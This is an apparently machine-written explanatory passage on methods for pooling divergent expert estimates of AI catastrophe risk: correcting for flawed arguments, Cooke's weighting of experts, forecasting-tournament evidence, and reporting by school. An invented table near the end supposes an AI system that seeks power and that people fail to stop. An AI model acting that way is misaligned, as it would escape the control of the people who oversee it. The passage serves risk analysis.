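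Environmental researchers have faced the same problem on a smaller scale. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, found that experts' judgments sometimes differed considerably. It suggests that such differences can reveal schools of thought, and that it may be better to analyze the decision separately with each expert's judgments than to combine them.

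### Allowing for a faulty argument

Outsiders can also adjust each estimate before comparing them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that a calculated risk is really the risk if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the earth. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

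P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The reader's overall estimate should be just over one in a million, about a thousand times higher than the report's. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

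For AI, a reader might think an argument is 80 percent likely to be sound and fall back on an estimate of 5 percent if it isn't. An expert's estimate of 0.1 percent then becomes

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% ≈ 1.1%

and an estimate of 99 percent becomes about 80 percent. Ord and colleagues note that the correction works in both directions, although they concentrate on very low estimates. In relative terms it changes those most. The 0.1 percent estimate rises roughly elevenfold, while 99 percent falls by less than a fifth.

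The correction raises school A's estimate from 1 percent to 1.8 percent and lowers school B's from 30 percent to 25 percent. The plain average is then 13.4 percent and the geometric mean of odds gives about 7.3 percent, so the government's decision still depends on which rule it uses to combine the estimates.

The chance that an argument is sound is hard to estimate, so Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts:

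P(*A*) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations are correct)

In Ord and colleagues' terms, Kelvin's estimate of the earth's age failed mainly because of its model, although the theory of heat flow was adequate. They also count research paradigms as part of the theory, so their formula is useful for thinking about rival schools. If the theory and the model each have a 90 percent chance of being adequate, and the calculations have a 99 percent chance of being correct, the argument has about an 80 percent chance of being sound.

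A second, independent argument for the same conclusion would help, because the chance that both were flawed would be about 4 percent. If both arguments came from the same school and relied on the same theory, that chance would be about 11 percent, even if their models and calculations were independent, because a flaw in the theory would undermine both. Many papers from one school can therefore leave its largest source of error unchanged.

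The method's weak point is the fallback estimate. Someone whose fallback is 0.1 percent would leave an estimate of 0.1 percent unchanged. No expert can supply a neutral fallback, because the schools also dispute what to believe about AI when a particular argument fails. Unlike a simple average, the formula does make readers state that belief.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

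Another way to choose weights is to test the experts. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method, which scientists have used to study nuclear accidents, ice sheets and a volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Cooke (2007) says such work aims to treat expert judgments as scientific data. He doesn't expect it to make the experts agree, because he thinks that is the job of science itself.

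The experts first answer test questions from their own field. The person running the exercise knows the answers, or will know them soon, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert usually gives three numbers: a low one that the true value has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to be above or below, and a high one that it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding.

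Each expert then gets two scores. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Over twenty questions, a calibrated expert should have about one true value below the lowest number, nine in each of the two middle intervals and one above the highest. An expert with five in each of the four intervals was far too confident and would score about 0.0001. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't do well just by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and anyone whose accuracy score is below a chosen threshold gets no weight.

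This method would help with schools A and B if accuracy on checkable questions correlated with accuracy about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives some evidence on this. It follows up the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose 169 participants also answered questions about the near future. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

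Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks, so weighting their estimates by accuracy would not have clearly favoured either those who feared a catastrophe or those who didn't.

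This does not show that the two sides' long-run estimates are equally good. The participants' accuracy varied so little that a link with their beliefs about risk would have been hard to detect, and many of the 38 questions were about subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

The two groups differed more clearly on AI progress. Both underestimated it, but superforecasters did so by more. They had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while domain experts had given 8.6 percent. Across this and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and domain experts 24.6 percent.

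How much these four results should change the weights depends on how independent they are. If they were fully independent, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds in the experts' favour by about 65. But language models improved faster than expected, and that one surprise may largely explain all four results. Counted as a single result, they would multiply the odds by between two and four. Even then, the experts would have earned credit only for predicting what AI can do.

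The follow-up supports pooling forecasts on ordinary questions. The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, although they were no more accurate than assuming that current trends would continue. People's separate mistakes can cancel out on such questions, but the follow-up can't show whether this also happens for catastrophe, where members of a school may all make the same mistake. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, which will allow a better test of whether people who forecast accurately over five to eight years tend to hold particular views on long-run risk.

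### Reporting by school

Advisers to a government should start by reporting each school's estimate separately, because a pooled number can hide disagreement. An average of 15.5 percent could come from one school that gave 1 percent and another that gave 30 percent, or from a group of people who all gave about 15.5 percent. With each estimate, the advisers should state how many people gave it, how they chose those people, and exactly what event the estimate refers to.

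If advisers also give a pooled estimate, they should show how it changes with the pooling rule and the weights. They can make this easier to use by calculating the weight at which the decision changes. In the example, the plain average exceeds 10 percent once school B has more than about 31 percent of the weight, but the geometric mean of odds does so only at about 64 percent. The government can then consider whether it trusts school B that much. It can't avoid this question by refusing to pool, because restricting AI and leaving it alone both imply some view about whom to believe.

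The advisers should also name the crux, the belief that does most to separate the schools. One way to find it is to ask each school to break its estimate into steps, as in this invented case:

| School | Chance that developers build a system that seeks power | Chance that people then fail to stop it | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| B | 40% | 75% | 30% |

The advisers can then swap the schools' figures one step at a time. If school A accepted school B's figure for the first step, its estimate would rise only to 2 percent. Accepting school B's figure for the second step instead would raise it to 15 percent, which is above the government's threshold. The crux is therefore whether people could stop such a system. An expert who doesn't know how to estimate the chance of catastrophe may still have good evidence on that question.

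Climate scientists have done something similar. For *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories* (2010), Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues interviewed fourteen leading researchers about how temperatures would respond to three scenarios. All fourteen said that the effect of clouds contributed most to their uncertainty about future temperature in every scenario. A government can use this kind of agreement to decide what research to fund, even when the experts' forecasts differ.

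Naming a crux will be harder in AI safety. Climate scientists share the physics they use to describe clouds, but schools A and B might not agree on what would count as stopping a system, or on whether a test with today's models is evidence about it. If the schools can't name a crux, the advisers should report that too, because more research of the kind either school already does is unlikely to bring their estimates together.
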